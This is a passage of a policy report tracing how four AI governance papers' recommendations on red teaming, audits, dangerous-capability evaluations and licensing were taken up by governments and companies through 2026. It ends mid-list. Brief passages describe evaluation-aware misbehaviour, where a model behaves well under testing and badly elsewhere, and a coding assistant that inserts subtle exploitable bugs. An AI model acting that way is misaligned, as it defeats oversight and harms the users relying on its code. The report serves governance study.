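# What governments and AI companies adopted, and ignored, from four multi-author AI governance papers

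## The four papers and the policies they are measured against

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance is the laws, standards, international agreements and company rules that shape how people build and use AI systems. Until 2023 very little of it dealt with the most capable general-purpose models. Advice on what rules for these models should contain came earlier, much of it from researchers at universities, non-profit institutes and AI companies. They often wrote in large groups and posted their work as preprints, which anyone can read and which have not first passed a journal's peer review. The preprints discussed here are on the server arXiv.

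The four papers are the malicious-use report of February 2018, the verifiable-claims report of April 2020, the extreme-risk evaluation paper of May 2023 and the frontier regulation paper of July 2023. Within six months of the last one, the US president had signed an executive order on AI safety, the British government had hosted the first international summit on the subject, and negotiators in Brussels had agreed on the EU's AI law. Some of the policies that followed the papers look much like their advice, but other recommendations are hard to find in any law or company policy.

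The four groups of authors overlap. Shahar Avin, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, co-wrote all four papers. Miles Brundage led the first two and co-wrote the last. Seven people are authors of both 2023 papers, which came out two months apart. So a proposal that appears in three of the papers does not have the support of three independent groups. Several authors later took government posts.

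### The malicious-use report (February 2018)

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) examined how criminals, terrorists and states might use AI to threaten other people's security, with technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. The work began at a two-day workshop that Brundage and Avin chaired in Oxford in February 2017. On the second day, a smaller group agreed that the field needed a research agenda and voted on which countermeasures looked useful and tractable. A draft was then circulated to the attendees and some outside specialists. Nearly half of the 26 authors worked at Oxford or Cambridge. The rest included staff of OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital-rights group), the Center for a New American Security (a Washington think tank) and the security company Endgame.

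They made four high-level recommendations:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate, prevent and mitigate malicious uses.
2. Researchers and engineers should take seriously that their work is dual-use, meaning that it can serve harmful ends as well as good ones. They should let this affect their priorities, and contact the relevant people when they can foresee a harmful application.
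3. The field should import best practices from areas with more mature methods for handling dual-use problems, such as computer security.
4. A wider range of stakeholders and experts should join the discussion.

Four research areas followed. The first was learning from cybersecurity, which covered red teaming (deliberately attacking or misusing a system to find its flaws before others do), confidential reporting of vulnerabilities and secure hardware. The second was whether researchers should sometimes delay or restrict publication. The third was a culture of responsibility among researchers, including protection for whistleblowers. The fourth was a mix of technical and policy measures, including monitoring hardware, talent, code and data.

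The material under these headings is mostly questions, such as whether some kinds of AI research should go through a risk assessment before publication, and for which resources monitoring might be feasible and appropriate. On openness, the authors wrote that their aim was "to foster discussion" and that they were not proposing a specific solution. The clearest exception is red teaming, which they wanted developers to use extensively, above all in critical systems.

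A government cannot adopt or refuse a question, so a question in the malicious-use report counts as ignored only if nobody pursued it. If researchers looked hard at pre-publication review and decided against it, their work still fulfilled the report's request.

### The verifiable-claims report (April 2020)

By 2020 many AI companies had published ethics principles, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether the companies followed them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) addressed this problem by collecting mechanisms that would let developers make more verifiable claims and let others check them. It defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that people can support or challenge with evidence and arguments.

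The ideas came out of a workshop in April 2019, and specialists then drafted the parts on their own fields. The 59 authors listed 30 institutions between them, including OpenAI, Google, Intel, the industry-backed Partnership on AI and the Montreal research institute Mila. According to a note on the first page, authorship implies endorsement of everything in the text only for the five corresponding authors. The paper as a whole did not go through formal peer review, according to an appendix.

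There are ten recommendations, one for each mechanism. Those on institutions are:

1. A coalition of stakeholders should set up a task force to research how to conduct and fund third-party audits. (A third-party audit is an assessment of a developer's claims, models or practices by a body independent of it.)
2. Developers should run red-teaming exercises and share their tools and practices.
3. Developers should pilot bias and safety bounties, which reward outsiders for finding flaws.
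4. Developers should share more information about AI incidents, including through joint channels.

Those on software are:

5. Standards bodies should work with academia and industry on audit-trail requirements for safety-critical uses. An audit trail is a record of how a system was built and how it ran.
6. Developers and funders should support research into interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, with a view to risk assessment and auditing.
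7. Developers should build, share and use tools for privacy-preserving machine learning.

And on hardware:

8. Industry and academia should develop security features for AI chips, or at least best practices for using secure hardware.
9. One or more AI labs should measure the computing power behind a single project in great detail, and report on whether others could do the same.
10. Government funders should substantially increase academics' access to computing power, so that they can check what industry claims.

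Several of these recommendations are modest. A single lab could have satisfied the ninth with one project, and the first is for a task force to study audits, not for audits themselves. A policy can therefore go well beyond the verifiable-claims report and still fall short of the 2023 paper's recommendations.

### The extreme-risk evaluation paper (May 2023)

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) covered a narrower subject, tests that would show whether a general-purpose model could do extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind. The others included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center (a non-profit that was already testing models for dangerous abilities), as well as academics and think-tank researchers. The paper drew on two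 events in February 2023, an online discussion of its topic and a one-day workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations. Some of the authors could carry out the paper's advice themselves, which makes it harder to say that companies "adopted" it.

Two of the paper's terms remain in use. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as help build a weapon or break into computer networks. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model tends to use its capabilities harmfully. The authors expected alignment evaluations to be harder to build, because a model may behave well in the settings testers think of and badly elsewhere.

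They asked four things of the developers of the most advanced models:

- invest in research on such evaluations;
- write internal policies for conducting them, reporting the results and responding to them;
- support outside research, including by giving access to models;
- educate policymakers and take part in setting standards.

For policymakers they offered another four, in a softer voice ("could" where the developers got "should"):

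- track dangerous capabilities and progress in alignment systematically, perhaps with a formal reporting process;
- invest in an ecosystem of external evaluators;
- mandate external audits of highly capable general-purpose systems, covering both the models and the developers' own risk assessments;
- build these evaluations into the regulation of deployment, and make clear that nobody should deploy a model that poses extreme risks.

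### The frontier regulation paper (July 2023)

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is the last of the four papers and the closest to a legislative proposal. It defines frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It gives three reasons for regulating them: dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and models spread through theft, imitation or deliberate release. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are the clearest example of the third problem.

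The paper's 24 authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, think tanks, universities and the law firm Akin Gump, and some contributed by attending a workshop on a draft. According to a disclaimer on the first page, the authors do not necessarily endorse every claim, and their authorship does not commit their organisations to anything. The paper is therefore not evidence that OpenAI as a company backed licensing, even though OpenAI staff are prominent among the authors.

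The authors thought that regulation would need at least three building blocks:

- processes for setting safety standards, with experts and a range of stakeholders involved;
- visibility for regulators, through registration, reporting or disclosure, monitoring and protection for whistleblowers;
- ways to ensure compliance, which run from voluntary certification through a supervisory authority with power to punish up to a licence for deploying, and possibly for developing, a frontier model.

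They also proposed a minimum set of safety standards. Developers should assess risks thoroughly, using evaluations of dangerous capabilities and controllability. They should have external experts scrutinise their models, follow standard protocols that tie deployment to the assessed risk, and keep monitoring for new information after release. The authors mentioned stricter practices, such as avoiding large jumps in capability between model generations, but called these nascent.

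Licensing drew much of the public attention, but Anderljung and colleagues considered it warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of a sufficient chance of large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They thought governments could start at once by encouraging standards and considering whether to give regulators more visibility.

### The instruments

This report compares the papers mainly with President Biden's Executive Order 14110, the Bletchley Park summit, the EU AI Act and its code of practice, and what AI companies do in practice. It also covers four later instruments, which extend the record to the end of 2026. The table lists the formal instruments but not company practice, which has no single date or text.

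| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | Bound federal agencies; reached companies only through existing statutes | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
| UK AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | None; a political declaration | Followed by further summits |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | May 2024 | Voluntary promises by companies | No enforcement mechanism |
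| EU AI Act | In force from 1 August 2024 | Binding regulation | Enforceable for general-purpose models; many other duties postponed |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | Voluntary to sign; a way to show compliance with the Act | In use |
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Binding state law | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Binding state law | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
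| US Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | Directs agencies; voluntary for companies | In force |

An American executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can impose duties on a private company only where Congress has already granted the power, and Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 for one reporting duty in Order 14110. The order's official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), introduced the category of dual-use foundation model. This is a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One example is helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons.

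A president can cancel a predecessor's executive orders. Donald Trump cancelled Order 14110 on his first day in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), less than fifteen months after it was issued. The AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside the US standards agency NIST, survived in altered form as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, reads the change as part of a federal move from AI safety towards AI security.

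At the Bletchley Park summit, the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI that created no legal duties. The summit matters here mainly because the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies beforehand and set up a state institute to test models. At the next summit, in Seoul, companies promised to publish frontier safety policies, which set out the safeguards, delays or halts that must follow from a model's test results.

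Of these instruments, the EU AI Act has the most legal force. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, before either of the 2023 papers. The chapter on general-purpose models was added later, during negotiations, according to the European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). That chapter puts extra duties on general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. One test for the category is the amount of computing used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Order 14110 used the same measure. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) and EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce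 AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

In between, the EU loosened other parts of the law. The European Parliament announced in a June press release, *AI Act* (2026), that it had approved "simplification measures", and the Council of member states gave its final assent later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that the amending regulation postponed most duties for high-risk systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, until 2 December 2027. The Act will take full effect only in 2028. This delay has limited relevance to the four papers, because their advice concerns the most capable models more than particular uses, and the start date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models did not change.

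Two American states have passed laws on frontier models, but Congress has not. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both place safety and reporting duties on large developers. Liu counts SB 53 among the state laws filling the gap left by federal inaction.

Trump's Order 14409 brought back part of the revoked approach in voluntary form, with a request that companies give the federal government up to 30 days with a new model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Order 14110. Models are selected on their cyber capabilities alone, and the order rules out mandatory licensing. Officials had until 1 August 2026 to write the testing framework. They finished it that month, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the White House had still not published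 it on 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. At that point, outsiders could not compare it with the four papers' proposals.

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A separate order that day made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Anyone searching federal documents from after that date will need both terms.

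Company practice is harder to define than any of these. It includes frontier safety policies, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, contracts with outside testers, and decisions to hold a model back. A company can usually rewrite its own policy whenever it likes, but it has less freedom where a legislature requires it to publish such a policy and follow it.

### Grades of uptake

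Uptake means that a recommendation appears in a policy or in a company's practice, whether or not the paper caused it. There are five grades:

- Binding: a law requires it.
- Voluntary: companies or governments promise it or practise it without a legal duty.
- Partial: they have adopted some of it, or a narrower version.
- Reversed: they adopted it and then withdrew it.
- Not taken up: no policy or established practice contains it.

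A recommendation can receive more than one grade. For example, government testing of models before release is voluntary under Order 14409, and also partial because the order covers only cyber capabilities. The EU code of practice is also mixed, because signing it is voluntary but the duties it helps companies meet are binding.

The grade also depends on how much each paper asked for. External audits are the clearest example. The 2020 paper asked for a task force to research them, and the May 2023 paper asked governments to mandate them. The July 2023 paper included outside scrutiny by experts in a minimum safety standard, with audits among the options for regulators. A company that voluntarily hires an outside tester has gone further than the 2020 request and partly met the July 2023 one, but the May 2023 request remains unmet until a government makes such audits compulsory.

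## How the papers' advice reached officials, and how to tell borrowing from coincidence

A grade of uptake means that a policy contains a recommendation, but doesn't show where the officials who wrote the policy got the idea. Officials rarely explain their sources, and the four papers' authors also gave similar advice in meetings, consultation responses and government jobs. A ministry could therefore get an idea from an author without anybody there opening the paper.

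Six kinds of evidence can help. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Similar ideas | The policy and the paper agree | Both may draw on an older source, or their authors may have had the same idea separately |
| Timing | The paper came first, so influence was possible | Drafting may have begun earlier, and other events fell in the same months |
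| Citation in an official document | Somebody in or near the process knew the paper | People often cite work in support of a decision they have already made |
| Authors in official posts | Somebody who held the paper's views was in a position to act on them | The author may have arrived too late, or had no say over the clause in question |
| Shared wording | A distinctive phrase or number in both texts makes coincidence unlikely | The phrase may have a common ancestor |
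| Testimony from drafters | A direct account of where a clause came from | Memories fail, and people like to claim credit |

This ranking is a rule of thumb. A citation from the month before a decision is stronger evidence of borrowing than an author taking office the year after it.

### Citations in official documents

The malicious-use report came out in February 2018. Two months later, the Artificial Intelligence Committee of Britain's House of Lords published *AI in the UK*, which covers some of the same ground in a passage on criminal misuse. The committee described how AI could automate spear phishing, in which an attacker tailors a fraudulent email to one person or organisation. It also discussed adversarial attacks, which cause image-recognition systems to misidentify objects, and asked whether researchers should withhold some of their work.

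The committee's passage on misuse does not cite the malicious-use report, although the similarity and timing alone would suggest that the report had quickly influenced it. On spear phishing, the peers cited written evidence from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The point about publication came from a visit to Cambridge, where researchers suggested that around 1% of AI research was too open to misuse to publish. Many of the malicious-use report's authors worked at those two universities, and the committee had taken most of its evidence before that report appeared. Most likely, the same group of researchers supplied ideas to both documents.

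The committee then recommended that public funders make applicants explain how others might misuse their research and how they would prevent it. The UK Government replied in June 2018 that its research funding body agreed, and that the body's existing ethics and peer-review processes would take such concerns into account. The government also said it would consider the risks of AI when writing its cyber-security science strategy, but neither answer created a new procedure.

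The July 2023 paper on frontier regulation has a better citation record, although the record comes from an interested party, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Researchers at this British non-profit helped write both of the 2023 papers. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) says the frontier regulation paper was cited in expert testimony to the US Senate and the House of Representatives, and in the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety.

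Two of the three citations came too late to have affected Order 14110. Samuel Hammond's House testimony dates from December 2023, and the interim report appeared in 2024. The Senate testimony of 25 July 2023 came before the order, but it was by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had co-written the extreme-risk evaluation paper two months earlier and who also chaired the international report. The citations show that experts who spoke to legislators knew the paper, but they are weak evidence that it persuaded anyone new, because witnesses choose their own references.

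GovAI wrote that a different publication, a study of the risks of releasing powerful models openly, "is referenced in the EU AI Act trilogue", the closing negotiations between the EU's institutions. In the same passage, it made no such claim for the frontier regulation paper, although it had every reason to mention a reference.

### Authors who took official posts

The best-documented link between the papers and government is Jade Leung, who co-wrote both 2023 papers. She had led OpenAI's work on governance, including frontier regulation, before joining the leadership of the British government's AI taskforce, which then became the AI Safety Institute, in the autumn of 2023. The institute announced her appointment as chief technology officer in its *Fourth progress report*, shortly before the Seoul summit of May 2024. By November 2025 she was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, according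 to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

Leung was one of the people who had asked for dangerous-capability evaluations, and went on to run the technical side of the first state body set up to carry them out. This is good evidence that the papers' ideas were present inside the institute, but weaker evidence about why the institute existed, because the government had settled on the mission before Leung arrived. In its first progress report, in September 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) already described technical evaluations as critical and wanted a neutral third party to develop them so that companies would not be "marking their own homework".

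By then, the taskforce's advisory board also included Paul Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center and a co-author of the extreme-risk evaluation paper, according to techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce*, published at the time. The centre's evaluation team, ARC Evals, became one of the taskforce's partners. The paper's influence is hard to separate from Christiano's because his organisation was testing models for dangerous abilities before the paper came out, and British officials could have learned the method directly from the people doing the testing.

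Two authors helped draft the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records that Markus Anderljung, lead author on the frontier regulation paper, became a vice-chair in the drafting. Bengio chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation. Of the documented cases, this one gave authors the most direct role in wording that companies must now deal with. However, the AI Act had already fixed the duties, and the code could only explain how a company might comply. The chairs and vice-chairs also worked through several rounds of consultation. Anderljung and Bengio could affect the detail of risk assessment under the code, but they could not add a licence or a duty that the Act lacked.

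The American evidence is thinner. GovAI reported that Anderljung and its director, Ben Garfinkel, met policymakers in Washington, and that it answered federal requests for comment on AI accountability and national priorities. Anton Korinek, another author of the July 2023 paper, gave a statement to a Senate forum, but it was about the labour market and came two days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024, but the institute was created as a result of the order, so his role there could not have influenced it.

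Besides these appointments, GovAI lent staff to governments. In 2023 it wrote memos for British policymakers and seconded people to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was then preparing the Bletchley summit. In 2024 some of its staff worked inside the AI Safety Institute, and others went to the OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises rich countries on policy. Anderljung had earlier spent time in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. He also gave evidence to an informal group of MPs and peers in March 2024, according to APPG AI's *Citizen Participation in AI! Navigating Disinformation and Deep Fakes* (2024).

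GovAI's annual reports are useful for facts such as who worked where and when. They are less reliable on results, because GovAI writes them partly for donors and has no reason to dwell on advice that officials ignored. Even so, GovAI mostly claimed only to have offered advice, provided expertise and given feedback, and did not credit itself with any particular clause. Its boldest claim in the 2023 report is that Lennart Heim's research on computing power "has shaped AI policy in both the US and UK", but Heim is not an author of any of the four papers.

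### How "frontier AI" spread

In June 2023 the British government's new research team was called the Foundation Model Taskforce and had an initial £100 million and a chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, according to the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The frontier regulation paper appeared on 6 July. On 26 July Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. On 7 September the government renamed its team the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November the countries at Bletchley Park signed a declaration about risks at the "frontier" of AI.

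Anderljung and colleagues claimed some of the credit in January 2024, writing on the legal website Lawfare that their July 2023 paper had "introduced the term". Researchers and companies had already used the word for the most advanced models, so the claim is more accurate for the definition than for the word.

The paper's definition of a frontier model, which depends on danger to public safety, did not spread as well as the term itself. The companies in the Frontier Model Forum instead required a frontier model to exceed the most advanced existing models and be able to perform a wide variety of tasks. The Bletchley Declaration is closer to the companies' version. It covers general-purpose models that "could perform a wide variety of tasks" and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The overlap in wording suggests that the British drafters borrowed from the companies, or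 that both drew on the same source. The paper may still have helped to popularize the word "frontier".

The taskforce's only stated reason for its new name was the "potentially significant frontier risks" it had just described in cyber-security and biology. The renaming came nine weeks after the paper and six weeks after the forum was founded, so the timing is consistent with influence from either. Leung's arrival doesn't show which one influenced the name, since the taskforce announced it only at the end of October, after the renaming.

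Critics objected mainly to the agenda that came with the word. A government that organises its work around the most advanced models can neglect the older and simpler systems that already affect people's jobs, benefits and policing. Hawes and Hall (2023), in *After the Summit*, reported that many commentators made this complaint about Bletchley. They quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, as saying that many people in industry, academia and civil society had rejected the summit's focus as too narrow. A second House of Lords committee took a similar view of British policy as a whole. According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the committee thought the government had become too attached to a narrow idea of AI safety and needed to pay more attention to near-term risks and economic opportunity.

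There is also the practical difficulty that the frontier moves, so a model can fall behind it and remain just as dangerous. The July 2023 paper's definition avoids this problem because it depends on what a model can do, while the Bletchley wording is more exposed to it.

### Other places the ideas could have come from

On 21 July 2023, fifteen days after the frontier regulation paper appeared, seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have both their own staff and outsiders test models before release, to share information about risks with governments and each other, to protect unreleased models from theft, and to let outsiders report flaws. All of these promises resemble advice in the four papers. But fifteen days is too short for the frontier regulation paper to have prompted an agreement that the White House had to negotiate with seven companies.

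The earlier papers could still have influenced the commitments. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic were among the seven companies that made them, and all four had staff who had co-written at least one of the papers. The researchers' ideas may therefore have reached the White House through their employers. Or the companies may have acted independently of the papers, promising what they already did or what they expected to cost little. For red teaming, the second explanation is simpler. The practice came from military planning and computer security, the malicious-use report had borrowed it from those fields, and several companies were using it by 2023.

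One way to separate the two accounts is to look for items that appear in the papers and in Order 14110 but not in the commitments. All of them cover test results and protection against theft. The order also required companies to notify the government when they were training a very large model, as Anderljung and colleagues pointed out, but the commitments did not. The July 2023 paper had recommended such visibility. The reporting duty is therefore more likely than the order's language on red teaming to reflect the paper's influence, though the strength of the case depends largely on how closely the order's wording matches the paper's.

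Officials could also have taken ideas from Senate hearings rather than from the papers. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the most capable models through a new agency. He testified eight days before the extreme-risk evaluation paper appeared and seven weeks before the frontier regulation paper. Any legislator who took up licensing that summer could have heard of it from him first. OpenAI staff helped write the frontier regulation paper, so the testimony and the paper may both have come from the same discussions inside the company.

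Officials did not need either 2023 paper for general ideas about risk management. NIST had already published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after Congress ordered it to write one. In it, NIST asked organisations to identify, measure and document the risks of their AI systems. Anderljung and colleagues noted that Order 14110 gave companies a reason to follow the framework, because they would want to be able to tell the government that they did. A policy that calls only for "risk assessment" is therefore very weak evidence of borrowing from the four papers.

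In December 2023 Politico published the most specific report about the drafting of the order, which said that RAND, an American research institute with long-standing government ties, had helped write it. If this is right, RAND is a more likely source than any of the four papers for at least some provisions. The papers could still have had an influence, since people and ideas moved between RAND and the papers' authors. Heim, for example, left GovAI to lead a research programme at RAND. But RAND's involvement is evidence of the papers' influence only if someone shows that its staff drew on them.

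Company lobbying may explain some of what governments adopted, but it better explains what they left out, because companies had the most to lose from compulsory audits and licences. Lobbying could have defeated a recommendation that had persuaded officials, so a recommendation's absence from the final law is weak evidence that nobody in government read the paper.

The evidence linking the four papers to Order 14110 is circumstantial. The links to Britain's testing institute and the EU code are firmer, and they come more through people than documents.

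### The dispute over who set the agenda

Some critics accept that the authors had influence but object to where it came from, and one of their complaints is about money. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI, was GovAI's largest funder, and in 2024 GovAI expected a new grant from it to cover most of GovAI's costs for two years. Open Philanthropy has also funded RAND. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, was still among GovAI's donors in 2025, alongside the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, which support similar causes.

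The same few organisations recur on the government side. Computer Weekly reported that the British taskforce's first researchers had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, among other places. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* also lists Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety as taskforce partners, along with ARC Evals and RAND. Former GovAI staff and fellows have gone to RAND, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the institute. A critic can reasonably say that agreement between an adviser, an evaluator and a research paper may reflect the view of one small circle.

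The reply is that the circle was small because few people worked in the field. When Hogarth took over the taskforce, the responsible department employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI. Any government that wanted to test advanced models in 2023 had to hire from the companies that built them or from the few non-profits that studied them. The partners also included commercial security and technology firms, such as Trail of Bits and Faculty. A shared funder also does not show that the funder dictated the conclusions, because foundations tend to support people who already agree with them. GovAI itself has said that it should reduce its dependence on a few donors.

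This reply deals with the charge of conspiracy better than with the problem of independence, because the policy debate could have lacked outsiders without anyone coordinating it. The lack of independence also means that a citation by Bengio, an evaluation by ARC Evals and a memo from GovAI should not be counted as three separate confirmations that the papers' advice was sound.

The other version of the complaint is that the companies themselves wrote the agenda. Hawes and Hall thought it reasonable to suspect that large technology companies had strongly influenced the summit's focus on long-term risks, since such companies had a record of playing down the known harms of their products and heading off rules against them. The second Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. (The related argument, that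 licences would protect established companies from competitors, belongs with licensing.)

Hawes and Hall also gave the best argument against their own suspicion. They argued that international work on long-term risk was valuable in itself and that no other forum seemed about to take it on. They added that it was not obvious the summit had held back cooperation on nearer risks, which was under way elsewhere. They welcomed the summit, provided it did not draw money or political attention away from everything else.

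The content of the papers counts against the strong form of the charge. Between them, the two 2023 papers, which had many company employees among their authors, raised mandatory audits, penalties and possible licences. Companies that wanted to escape regulation would hardly have asked for these. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2024 that self-regulation was "very unlikely to provide sufficient protection", and that for the riskiest systems the developer should bear the burden of proof. Company influence is easier to see in the choice of subject, because people who build frontier models, or study them for a living, were always likely to treat those models as the main problem.

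### The 2018 advice on who should take part

Two of the malicious-use report's four high-level recommendations were about how policy is made, and one of these was that policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. This was largely an aspiration in 2018, but it has since become routine in Britain. After about eighteen weeks as chair, Hogarth wrote in his second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, that his team had a combined 150 years of experience in frontier AI research. By May 2024 the AI Safety Institute had more than 30 technical researchers. The American institute set up a consortium of outside organisations, which GovAI joined in January 2024, and the EU brought in academics to lead the drafting of its code.

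The grade is voluntary for Britain and the United States, where ministers and presidents can reshape these bodies at will, as the Trump administration did with the American one. In the EU it is partly binding, because the AI Act provides for a panel of independent scientific experts. The report's influence is doubtful. Governments began hiring on this scale five years after it appeared and within a year of ChatGPT's release, which is enough to explain the timing. The report did, however, come from within the group that officials turned to when they began hiring.

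The recommendation to involve a wider range of stakeholders and experts has done less well, and counts as only partly adopted. The British taskforce looked beyond computer science for its advisory board, which included Helen Stokes-Lampard, a former chair of the Royal College of General Practitioners, the professional body for family doctors. The Bletchley summit included governments from outside the usual group of rich democracies, among them Brazil, India, Indonesia and Nigeria. But the organisers invited few of the non-governmental organisations that work on human rights, safety and security. Hawes and Hall, who defended the summit on most other points, found this criticism hard to dispute, and added that research on responsible AI needed social scientists as well as technologists. Many of the people left out had no part in setting the summit's agenda, though they could discuss it at events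 they held around the summit.

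## Deciding which models are regulated

When the two 2023 papers appeared, the EU's draft law regulated AI by its use. The European Commission's 2021 proposal banned a few uses, placed strict duties on high-risk ones and few on the rest. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis written soon after negotiators agreed on the law, the Commission expected high-risk uses to make up no more than 5% to 15% of all AI applications. Companies that trained the underlying models only had to cooperate with companies that built products on them.

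### The case for looking at the model

Shevlane and colleagues cited the draft EU AI Act as a policy that focuses on where people deploy AI. They objected that a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities could pose risks even in a setting that seems harmless. Few people would call a coding assistant a high-risk use, for example, but the paper lists cyber-offence among its nine dangerous capabilities and includes under it a coding assistant that inserts subtle bugs for later exploitation. Shevlane and colleagues wanted tools for assessing both the setting and the model, but limited their paper to the model.

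Anderljung and colleagues gave another reason, based on how companies sell these models. A developer can offer one model to everybody through a chatbot or a programming interface, and other businesses then build it into many products. If the developer deals with a dangerous capability in the model itself, smaller companies can build on the model with more confidence.

The objection to this approach is that harm also depends on what people do with a model. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* notes that a deploying organisation's decisions can change how well a system works and whose rights it affects. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, has also criticised the Act's account of who supplies what to whom as too simple for how companies now build AI. Neither 2023 paper proposed scrapping rules on uses, though, and Anderljung and colleagues wanted their proposed rules to complement them.

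"Frontier AI Regulation" also excludes narrow models, even dangerous ones. A system trained only to find toxic molecules could help someone make a chemical weapon, but the paper leaves such systems to more targeted laws.

"Frontier AI Regulation" acknowledges a practical problem with its definition. If the rules cover models with dangerous capabilities, a regulator has to know something about a model's capabilities before deciding whether its developer must test for them. The paper therefore refers to models that *could* have such capabilities, and suggests that regulators assume this of the next generation of leading models. Some authors preferred a definition based on whether a developer was trying to push general capabilities beyond what already existed. All the authors accepted that the wording was too imprecise for a law.

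The alternative, which defines frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced systems and doesn't mention danger, has been adopted more widely. The British government used this kind of definition for the Bletchley summit. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) later used a similar one, even though Anderljung was also the lead author of the frontier regulation paper.

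### Where the EU's systemic-risk tier came from

EU governments were arguing about general-purpose AI well before either 2023 paper. Slovenia, which chaired the Council of member states in late 2021, wanted to exclude it from the Act. France, which took over the chair a few months later, proposed rules for it. The Council's position of December 2022 extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems, but a developer could avoid these duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service.

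ChatGPT had come out a few days earlier, and the European Parliament had not yet settled its position. In June 2023 it voted to require developers of all foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, with help from independent experts. The vote came three weeks after the extreme-risk evaluation paper and three weeks before the frontier regulation paper, so the papers are a poor explanation for the EU's decision to regulate models at all. CERRE attributes the decision to the arrival of large models such as ChatGPT.

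Parliament's text treated all foundation models alike. The separate tier for the most capable ones was developed that autumn, during Spain's presidency of the Council. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a presidency note dated 17 October, suggested basic transparency duties for every foundation model and further duties for "very capable" ones. It defined these as models whose capabilities went beyond the state of the art and that people might not yet fully understand. A third group of duties would apply to general-purpose systems with very large numbers of users. A week later, the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement issued with three European AI companies, described the same three-tier plan.

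The presidency wrote that nobody could yet measure such capabilities directly, and that researchers had found stand-ins for them, such as the amount of computing used in training. It proposed a mechanism with four parts:

1. Negotiators would set a threshold in FLOP to match the best models expected in 2024 or 2025.
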